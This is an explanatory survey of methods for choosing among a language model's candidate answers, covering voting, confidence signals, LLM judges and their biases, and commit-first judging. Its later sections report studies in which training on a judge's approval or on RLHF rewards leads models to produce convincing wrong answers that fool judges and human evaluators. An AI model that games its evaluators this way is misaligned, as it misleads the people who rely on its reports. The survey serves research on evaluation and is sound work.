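The intrinsic selection method of Giannone and colleagues measures the model's confidence near the end of each candidate answer. It calculates the entropy of the token distributions there, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens, and selects the candidate with the lowest median entropy. The length of this final section depends on the average length and entropy of all the candidates for the question.

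One comparison of intrinsic selection with voting used seven sets of mathematics, science and programming questions and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 38.8% for a single sample, 44.1% for intrinsic selection and 46.0% for voting. Coverage with 32 candidates was 66.8%, so neither method recovered much of the selection gap. Voting was clearly better on the three AIME contests and intrinsic selection on the other four sets. If larger sets count for more, intrinsic selection is slightly ahead, at 41.9% against 40.9% for voting.

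The method also worked for turning pictures of objects into computer-aided design models, a task where voting is impractical. On objects from a dataset the model had not trained on, the average overlap between the generated shape and the real one rose from 0.41 to 0.45. The best of 128 candidates averaged 0.83. On difficult medical questions graded against detailed criteria, intrinsic selection did 1.5% worse than a single sample. Giannone and colleagues explain that the most confident response doesn't necessarily cover everything a good one should.

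For hard problems, the program uses the same signal while the model is still writing. The model starts 16 solutions in parallel and writes them in steps of 128 tokens. Between steps, the program can drop solutions with high recent entropy and continue several copies of those with low recent entropy. This is a form of particle filtering, a statistical method that repeatedly moves computation to the most promising of many parallel guesses.

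On the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on the 2026 contest, from 5.6% to 14.7%, but individual runs ranged from 4.9% to 26.3%. Each contest year has only 30 problems, so its hardest quarter is seven or eight problems. On the medical questions, resampling raised the average score by 8.7%, although selecting among finished responses had lowered it.

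These results are hard to reconcile with Kong and colleagues' finding that early confidence on hard problems is a bad sign. Resampling favours confident solutions at every stage, including the early stages, yet it helped on problems chosen for their difficulty. The models and tasks differ, and moving computation between unfinished solutions is different from choosing a finished one. No experiment has compared the two approaches directly.

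### A gain from the wrong cause

*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (Zheng and Kurban, 2026) shows that a comparison can easily overstate how much a selection signal helps. Zheng and Kurban studied models that answer questions about images. Such a model may guess from the wording of the question without using the picture, and a vote among its answers can't reveal this. Under their selection rule, they therefore also ask the model the same question about altered versions of the image, such as cropped or slightly rotated ones, and give more weight to answers that stay the same.

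On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the new rule beat an ordinary vote because it added short answers, which suited the task better, and not because it used altered images. With a Qwen model, the ordinary vote was right 54.4% of the time and the new rule 86.2%. The ordinary vote used eight answers with written-out reasoning, and the new rule added 24 short answers without reasoning, taken from altered images. When Zheng and Kurban took the 24 short answers from the original image instead, a simple vote over all 32 answers was right 87.6% of the time.

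This control also matched or beat the new rule, within the noise, on the other three benchmarks. The signal didn't improve the choice of answer, even though it depended on the image. In an earlier run, replacing the altered images with blank ones lowered the rule's accuracy on TextVQA to 7.9%.

Zheng and Kurban tested confidence-based rules against the same control. Self-certainty often did worse than the control, scoring only 47.1% on TextVQA, and votes weighted by confidence did about as well as the control. The study covers two 7-billion-parameter models, so larger models might behave differently. But any method that draws extra samples in a new format needs this kind of control.

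### Changing which answer is most common

If the model's most common answer is wrong, another option is to change the model. *Test-Time Self-Play*, by Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), does this for one programming problem at a time, without any tests for that problem. One copy of the model writes related practice problems, each with a program that solves it. Running that program on chosen inputs gives the correct outputs, so each practice problem has tests. A second copy tries to solve these problems and learns from the results.

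The copy that writes the problems also learns. If the second copy solves a share r of its attempts at a practice problem, the writer's reward is

1 − 2·|r − ½|.

This is highest when half the attempts succeed, so the problems stay neither too easy nor too hard. After training, the second copy attempts the original problem.

Yoshiyama and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and LiveCodeBench problems that the model solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Training without tests for the original problems raised the share of correct programs among eight attempts by 35 percentage points, mostly within ten steps.

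A vote that groups programs by their outputs did slightly better than training when the correct group was the largest. When the correct group was the second largest, the vote's accuracy dropped sharply and training did better. When it was third or lower, the vote could not select it, but training still solved some of the problems. One would expect this pattern if training makes correct programs more common instead of choosing among the existing ones.

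Training made almost no difference on problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time. Sorting the problems this way required the answer key, so a user would not know in advance which ones could benefit. The method also requires retraining the model for every problem, and it needs an interpreter to run the practice programs. For an essay or a research plan, the model could still invent practice tasks, but no program could produce their correct answers.

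## How well do language models judge rival answers?

Votes and confidence scores don't assess whether an answer makes sense. A model judge reads the answers, so it could in principle pick out one correct answer among many wrong ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how often 21 models picked the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a set of everyday requests, the judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs where the experts had a preference. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect correctness instead of taste, agreement ranged from 65% to 96%. After a correction for chance agreement, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench. How well a judge matches people's preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether it can recognise correct answers.

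### Formats and their costs

A judge can score each answer alone, compare two answers, or rank a whole list. Ranking a list takes only one call. But *ListK* (2026) finds that general-purpose models rank lists poorly and tend to follow the order of the items in the prompt.

When answers are compared in pairs, a rule is needed to combine the results. In a knockout tournament, the winner of each comparison goes on to the next round. Another method compares every pair and ranks the candidates by the results. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes three ways to do this ranking. Copeland's method uses wins and losses, Elo updates a rating after each comparison, as in chess, and the Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a strength so that the difference between two candidates' strengths predicts which one wins.

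| Format | Judge calls for n candidates | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the whole list | 1 | 1 |
| Scoring each answer alone | n | 16 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 15 |
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 |

Many judges favour the answer in one position in the prompt, so researchers often ask about each pair in both orders. This doubles the last two figures to 30 and 240. Each comparison also includes two answers. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, estimate that their knockout needs up to about four times as many input tokens as judging candidates one at a time.

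A knockout needs few comparisons, but one mistake can eliminate the best candidate. Suppose the judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time. If only one of 16 candidates is correct, its chance of winning all four rounds is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the judge compares all pairs, the correct candidate wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average, and each wrong one only about 7, so the correct one usually comes first. The difference matters less when correct answers are common. If each candidate is correct with probability one half, the winner of the knockout is correct about 95% of the time. Guan and Du found that redrawing the bracket at random changed their results little, because most problems had several correct candidates.

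Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use a compromise between a knockout and all pairs. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours, so that it appears once in each position. The k candidates that do best become pivots, and the judge then compares every candidate with each pivot. This takes at most

n + k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons, or 58 for 16 candidates and three pivots. Kwok and colleagues tested it on 20 attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long jobs on a computer's command line. Single attempts succeeded 52.6% of the time. Selection with one pivot raised this to 65.8%, and comparing all pairs raised it to 67.4% with five times as many comparisons.

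### Position, length and the judge's own writing

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing models each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a question with the answers in the same order does not reveal this bias, because Qwen gave almost identical verdicts every time.

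The bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one. Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of just 4 points for the same model on MT-Bench. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when two answers are close in quality. Such pairs are likely to be common in selection, since the candidates usually come from the same model.

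If a tournament shows each pair of answers in only one order, the judge's preference for a position can decide these close comparisons. Guan and Du ask the judge in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and otherwise pick a winner at random. This replaces a systematic error with a random one, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling the answers apart.

Scoring answers one at a time does not entirely avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that when a prompt lists the possible scores with descriptions, judges favour scores at particular places in the list. All candidates are scored with the same list, so this bias probably pushes their scores together more than it favours any one of them. Shuffling the list a few times reduces the error for most models.

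Older studies found that judges strongly favoured long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, at most about 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. They used only one prompt and one measure of length, and did not conclude that the bias has disappeared. If a judge favours length, drawing more candidates makes the problem worse, because the longest of 100 answers is usually longer than the longest of four.

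A judge may also favour its own writing. This is hard to measure, since a strong model's answers may in fact be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a judge picks its own wrong answers more often than those of a similarly capable model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no right answers and found that the preference disappeared when judges were not told whose work they were scoring. When the work was labelled, judges scored it higher if the label said it was their own and lower if the label said it was another's, whoever had produced it.

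A judge's fixed bonus for one model's writing can change the winner only when the candidates come from several models. If they all come from that model, the bonus raises every score equally. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour other models from their own family, so replacing a judge with another model from that family may not remove the bias.

### Why good agreement can hide poor choices

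A judge's scores can agree fairly well with reference scores and still be of little use for choosing among answers to one question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures usefulness by recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

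Each quality is an average over all prompts. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The best choice gives 0.90 and a random one 0.74 on average, so the possible gain is 0.16. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and recovery is zero. A judge that always picked the second-best candidate would get 0.70, which is worse than choosing at random, so its recovery would be −27%.

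The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and one from a version with 405 billion. GPT-5 scored the answers one at a time from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data.

The correlation between the two was 0.47 over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Recovery was 21%, and GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

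The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others. These differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement about them raises the correlation but doesn't help a judge choose among four answers to the same prompt. Given these shares of variance, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that gave all four answers the average reference score for their prompt would have a correlation of 0.9 with the reference scores but a recovery of zero.

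Ties also make the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the rule picked one of them at random.

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts. Recovery ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2, and every judge's overall correlation was higher than its correlation within prompts. A smaller trial was closer to ordinary best-of-n. GPT-4.1-mini judged four answers from one model to each of 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2%, and the recovery figure is very uncertain with so few prompts.

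Including bad answers in a test can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, though it was no better at distinguishing the original four answers. This is another reason to test a scorer on answers from the model that will write the candidates.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

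If GPT-5 can detect a difference between two answers but gives both the same score, asking it to compare them directly should help. Landesberg tested this by asking GPT-5 to choose the better answer in each of 7,000 pairs. Compared with scoring, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Where the scores had tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, GPT-5 almost always chose one, and its choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often detect differences that its scores did not show. However, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflated recovery.

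Comparisons did worse than scores when the judge compared every pair of four candidates. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26% with scores and 12% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's was 80% with scores and 69% with comparisons, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 80% is so far from the 21% in the main test that the results are hard to compare. Still, they show that the gain in the best-of-two test may not carry over to larger groups.

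A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is asked to compare. In Guan and Du's knockout method, five copies of a judge each compare two answers on one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, and the majority decides which answer advances. Guan and Du sampled eight candidates per problem from GPT-5.2 and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. On 150 AIME problems, this method was right 82.7% of the time. When the five judges instead voted on which solution was better overall, accuracy was 69.3%, close to the 66.0% of self-consistency. Having the aspect judges approve or reject each candidate separately gave 78.0%, so most of the improvement came from the aspects.

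On a set of difficult academic questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general knockout scored 43.3%, worse than the 48.0% from an ordinary vote, while the knockout with aspects scored 49.7%. Across the models and tasks in the study, a majority of the aspect judges preferred the correct answer in 78% to 92% of comparisons between a correct answer and a wrong one.

Users can also add a criterion of their own. When Guan and Du gave extra weight to conciseness, the selected mathematics solutions became 8% to 16% shorter, and the number of correct answers fell by at most three in any test.

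### Finer scores for long tasks

Kwok and colleagues keep numerical scores but get more information from them. A judge normally writes the score it considers most probable. Their method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

expected score = Σ probability of score · score

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and gives another answer 90% and 10%. It would most likely write 5 for both, but their expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9.

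Language models judged pairs of successful and failed Terminal-Bench attempts more accurately with more score levels, repeated evaluations, and separate criteria. Going from 1 to 20 score levels raised the share of correct choices from 73.1% to 77.5%, and averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. The three criteria were whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. Single criteria gave 75% to 76%, and all three together gave 78.3%. Repetition only averages out random errors, so it doesn't help when the judge misses the same convincing mistake every time.

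In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The failed one compared its results with those from an altered copy of the database. In 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the successful attempt higher 12 times and gave both the same score 88 times. With expected scores on a 20-point scale, the successful attempt scored higher 77 times and the failed one 23 times. If the ordinary judge had broken its ties at random, it would have been right about 56 times, so expected scores added about 21 correct choices, fewer than the change from 12 to 77 suggests.

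Some companies do not reveal token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.1%, but the test counted ties as errors, and GPT-5.5's own scores had tied 10.9% of the time. Breaking those ties at random would have raised its accuracy to about 80.4%, so this test does not show that the finer scores carried any extra information.

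On complete tasks, the method recovered a moderate part of the possible gain:

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Average single attempt | Selected | Coverage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The SWE-bench candidates came from three different models. The best of these, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% of the tasks alone, so selection added only 1.4 points over always using that model. On medical tasks in a simulated patient-record system, selection raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

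### Running checks instead of reading

An agent's record of its work may leave out the evidence needed to judge the result. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the scores that Kwok and colleagues' method gave to 180 attempts at 36 Terminal-Bench tasks. 139 of the scores were between 0.45 and 0.55, and in 14 of the tasks the two best scores were less than 0.02 apart.

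Part of this clustering probably comes from the formula. The method turns two scores between 0 and 1 into a win probability,

1 / (1 + e^−(difference in scores)),

which cannot exceed 0.73 even for the largest possible difference. If the 180 figures are averages of these probabilities, as their range suggests, they have to be fairly close to one half. Selection depends only on their order, so close scores do harm only if random errors are large enough to change it.

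Sun and colleagues' own method tests the finished work. It first reruns the agent's recorded commands to recreate the files the agent left behind. One model then writes a list of requirements from the task description and basic information about the starting files, without seeing the agent's account of what it did. Other models challenge the list, propose tests, run them and review the results. A fixed program turns the results into one of five verdicts, from verified to refuted, and the method selects the candidate with the best verdict.

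Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on the 36 tasks where some of the five attempts succeeded and others failed. With the same model as judge, running checks found a successful attempt in 30 tasks, and Kwok and colleagues' method found one in 24. But token probabilities were not available for this model, so Kwok and colleagues' method could not use expected scores. Using another model with available token probabilities, Kwok and colleagues had reported a result equivalent to about 28 of the 36. Sun and colleagues also counted a task as a success if a successful attempt tied for first place, which could favour a method with only a few possible verdicts. The checks took tens of minutes per attempt, while a comparison took seconds.

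The six failures had three causes. In two tasks, the checks relied on files the agent had produced, so they confirmed a wrong result. In two others, the checks rejected the only successful attempt because they applied one requirement too literally. In the remaining two, the system could not run the decisive test.

Running checks can also find errors that a benchmark misses. One program for computing eigenvalues had passed the official tests, but the system tried 4,083 matrices and found one where the program gave a wrong result. This makes a scorer more like a checker, but only for work that a computer can run or inspect.

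### Limiting what a judge can overrule

Another way to use an unreliable judge is to restrict when its choice counts. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) compares several selection rules on the same candidate answers, written by models with 3 billion parameters. The judge was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several documents.

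| Selection rule | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge decides | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Restricted rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

A judge free to decide barely beat the majority vote on the two large sets and did worse on the small one. On HotpotQA, the restricted rule normally keeps the majority's answer. The judge can replace it only if it does not appear word for word in the retrieved documents and the judge's choice does. If neither appears, the rule can return a newly written answer that does.

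The judge can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the wrong answer is in the documents and the right one is not. On the 30 new questions, the rule kept the majority's answer 22 times, used the judge's choice four times and used a new answer four times. It never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and it got two more questions right than the majority vote. But requiring an exact match also blocks correct answers that are worded differently from the documents, and a phrase can appear in a document without answering the question.

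The evidence that restricting the judge caused the improvement is weaker than it appears from the table. On GSM8K, the rule returns a newly calculated answer that comes with a consistency check, or the majority answer if it can't read a new one, so it never uses the judge's choice. On HotpotQA, some of the gain may also come from new answers instead of better selection. The advantage over the unrestricted judge was within the range of chance on GSM8K and borderline on both HotpotQA sets. On the 30 new questions, the judge scored 10 points below the vote, a difference of three answers.

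## Why do convincing wrong answers survive selection?

A judge without a reference answer can rely only on the answer's text and its own knowledge of the subject. If that knowledge doesn't settle the question, the judge can only go by how right the answer looks. It can reject a wrong answer that contradicts itself or skips a step, but it will probably accept one with no visible fault, so convincing wrong answers tend to survive selection.

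In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the reply found no error in any of three runs. The same judge flagged the mistake when it was also given the passages.

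Paying more for a judge made little difference to accuracy. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges on claims that had to agree with a source. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct claims and its accuracy on wrong claims, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

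Wahi (2026) ran LLM judges for several months and reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that they gave code too much credit for good variable names, tidy structure and comments, and gave too little weight to defects that can be found only by working out what the program will do.

### How far approval can drift from accuracy

Suppose a share a of the answers is correct. The judge accepts a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR of all answers, and someone who trusts it would take this as the model's accuracy. Write FNR for the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, which is 1 − TPR. Subtracting a gives

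judged accuracy − true accuracy = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives this formula and points out that the difference can never exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. (This is a different Zhou from the first author of *Variation in Verification*.)

Zhou and colleagues measured one judge's false-positive rate at 32% on a weak model's mathematics answers and 83% on a strong model's. The table applies the formula to both rates, assuming that the judge rejects 10% of correct answers.

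| True accuracy | Gap if FPR = 32% | Gap if FPR = 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 points | 64 points |
| 60% | 7 points | 27 points |
| 90% | −6 points | −1 point |

A judge has few wrong answers to accept when the model is usually right, and it may even underrate the model. When the model is usually wrong, the judge's overall error depends almost entirely on its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Selection is most vulnerable when a strong model works on questions that are too hard for it, because the model makes many errors and they are hard to spot.

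The gap between judged and true accuracy differs from the selection gap, which compares the returned answers with the best ones available. A judge that accepted every answer would have the largest possible gap between judged and true accuracy, but choosing among the answers it accepted would do no worse than choosing at random.

### Sixteen programs per problem

Zhou tested what best-of-n does to this gap. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems and judged them itself, without seeing the unit tests. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the test pass rate. When the judge chose from 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

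These figures imply that the judge approved about 47% of single programs and 88% of the programs it chose from sets of 16. Approval rose by 41 points while true success rose by only 2 points, so almost all of the added approvals were for wrong programs.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the model can't solve a problem, and the judge accepts each wrong program with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one of 16 is

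1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%.

So even a fairly strict judge would approve at least one program for more than half of the unsolvable problems. In a separate measurement, Qwen3-1.7B accepted about 45% of its own wrong programs. Its verdicts on programs for the same problem are probably correlated, because with independent verdicts it would have approved at least one program for almost every problem. Extra attempts matter mostly on the harder problems, as they do when sampling until a test accepts.

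With a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, the gap at 16 candidates was 38 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap depended on the prompt. A strict prompt gave −11 points, so the judge approved fewer programs than were correct, while a lenient prompt gave +72 points for the same programs. A lenient prompt makes approval easier, which can greatly change the gap without changing which program the judge ranks highest. The gap therefore shows how much to distrust the approval rate, but test results are needed to tell whether selection helped.

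### Training on the judge's approval

In self-play, the model judges its own answers and trains on the verdicts, so errors it accepts become more common. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer a set of GSM8K questions four times each, judge the answers, and learn to prefer the ones it accepted to the ones it rejected.

On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Before training, the model was right 20.9% of the time, and the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. The formula gives

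0.791 · 0.651 − 0.209 · 0.036 = 0.507,

which matches the measured gap of 51 points. After training, the gap was 74 points, close to the ceiling of 79. The judge now accepted about 91% of wrong answers. A larger Qwen model that had played no part in the training accepted 77% of them, and even a panel of three judges that all had to agree accepted more than half.

Zhou also trained the model with the answer key in place of the judge. The gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. The accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. They were also shorter than before training, so the judge was probably not just rewarding length.

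Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning mode and asking for a short structured answer, so that it would make many errors on easy questions. When the model could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 9 points. When a Gemma model replaced Qwen, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and the other two showed no inflation. Training on a judge's approval can therefore produce convincing errors, but doesn't always.

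### Making the judge answer first

A judge may accept a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports this for GPT-4 on elementary mathematics. In a test of ten questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced it to 3.

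As a remedy, Zhou has the judge write down its own answer before comparing anything and accept the candidate only if the two final answers match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this commit-first judging. Qwen3-4B judged the wrong answers from the self-play experiment under four procedures, and the table shows how many it accepted under each. Zhou used all the test questions for the first and last rows and 128 of them for the middle two.

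| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer it sees | 90.6% |
| Is told to solve the problem itself, then scores the answer | 71.9% |
| Writes its own answer first, accepts only a match | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the candidate, accepts only a match | 1.0% |

In the last case the judge also accepted 97% of correct answers. Hiding the candidate adds almost no benefit once the judge has committed to its own answer.

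Zhou concludes that seeing a candidate normally biases the judge towards it. That is plausible, but the second and third procedures differ in more than the order of the steps. Under commit-first judging, the verdict depends on whether the candidate matches the judge's own answer, so the judge can't later accept a different one. The amount of reasoning may matter too. Zhou's ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, whereas in the repeat with Gemma, the judge that solved the problems first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on.

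The judge's own accuracy limits how often commit-first judging can go wrong. Let s be the share of questions that the judge answers correctly, among those where the candidate is wrong. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, it can match a wrong candidate only when the judge makes the same mistake. Therefore

FPR ≤ 1 − s.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%. The measured 1.2% is lower because two wrong answers often differ. The 71.9% for the judge that was only told to solve the problem is far above the limit, so its verdicts must have depended on the candidate. For a new task, s must be measured on questions that the writing model gets wrong. These tend to be harder than average, so using the judge's overall accuracy would underestimate the limit.

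The bound applies to a single candidate, and drawing many weakens the protection. Suppose the judge has committed to a wrong answer that the writing model gives 5% of the time. The chance that at least one candidate matches it is 56% with 16 candidates and over 99% with 100. As the number of candidates grows, the rule gets closer to always returning the judge's own answer, so for a question with a short answer, one could just ask the judge. Commit-first selection is more useful when the candidate contains something the judge's answer lacks, such as a better explanation or a faster program.

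### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In Zhou's programming experiment, committing to a program first made the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, worse. Its gap at 16 candidates rose from 59 to 64 points because most of the programs it committed to were wrong. Qwen3-8B improved, with its gap falling from 38 to 23 points, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found the same dependence when they compared GPT-4o's verdicts against those of human graders. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.46 on questions GPT-4o had itself answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it had got wrong. A reference answer written by GPT-4o raised the second figure only to 0.24, while one written by a person raised it to 0.67.

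A wrong reference can also mislead a judge directly. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 and explained that its corners lay on a line, but the area is 3. A judge that trusted this reference would reject the right answer.

Gozel studied whether people who build AI products use commit-first judging, and what happens when they do. Eight widely used evaluation frameworks had 24 default judge configurations where the method could apply, and none used it. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, as in the second row of the table above. The instruction had the same typo in all nine, which shows that developers had copied it from a common source.

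Gozel then ran a search against one of these configurations. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python programs per round for twelve rounds, and each new round started from the two best programs of the previous one. Gozel calls this best-of-N, though it repeats the selection twelve times. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests, which the search could not use, measured whether the program was correct. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

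| Task | Shipped judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Two other tasks showed no such failures, because Sonnet solved them from the start.

On the interval task, the winning program also merged intervals that do not touch, so that 1–2 and 3–4 became 1–4. The judge, Opus, quoted the faulty line, described its effect correctly and gave this as a reason for full marks. The mistake was already present in the first round, so the search did not have to find it. In a single run with a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, only 4 of the 96 programs were faulty ones that the judge passed, and the search ended with correct programs. Sonnet could therefore write a correct program, but Opus's scores did not favour it.

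On the duration task, Opus had committed to a program that accepted malformed input. In one run, the search ended on programs that scored 0.99 but passed 0.667 of the hidden tests, the same share as Opus's own program. In the other run, the share passed recovered to 0.958. Gozel concludes that commit-first judging changes the search's target from what the judge finds convincing to what the judge believes.

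Gozel recommends having the judge solve the tasks beforehand and grading its solutions, which cost only pennies here. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts, Haiku solved it three times, and neither solved the duration task. These scores fit most of the results, but they would not have predicted that commit-first judging with Opus would work perfectly on the interval task. If Opus is right one time in three, the chance of a correct commitment in both runs was only one in nine. The judge commits once per run, so one wrong commitment can spoil all 96 verdicts. This check also needs hidden tests or an answer key.

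### Answers that cannot match

Commit-first judging, like voting, only works when answers can match. A research plan can differ from the judge's own and still be good. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar problem with news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its criticisms more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

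Zhou suggests that for open-ended work the judge could commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests, but has not tried this. A judge's criteria can have the same omissions as its answers. Zhou also mentions a separate mechanism, in which a second model argues against the candidate answer.

### Candidates already shaped to please

The persuasive errors described so far came from selection or from training within the experiment. Models may also tend to produce them before the experiment begins, because developers commonly train models to get high scores from a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

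Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved more of the model's answers after it was trained with RLHF, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in two versions of the question-answering test, and from 30% to 48% for programs. Wrong programs from the RLHF-trained model could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first one.

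In a later ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the original paper's code that cast doubt on the cause of its results. The training program had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the texts at all. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could earn a higher reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one version of the question-answering experiment and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

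They did not repeat the human study or test the other two versions, and they agree that optimising for human approval can create incentives to mislead. The original figures still show that people with little time can fall for convincing wrong answers. The figures are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, but they illustrate what happens when a scorer lacks the material it needs to recognise a correct answer.

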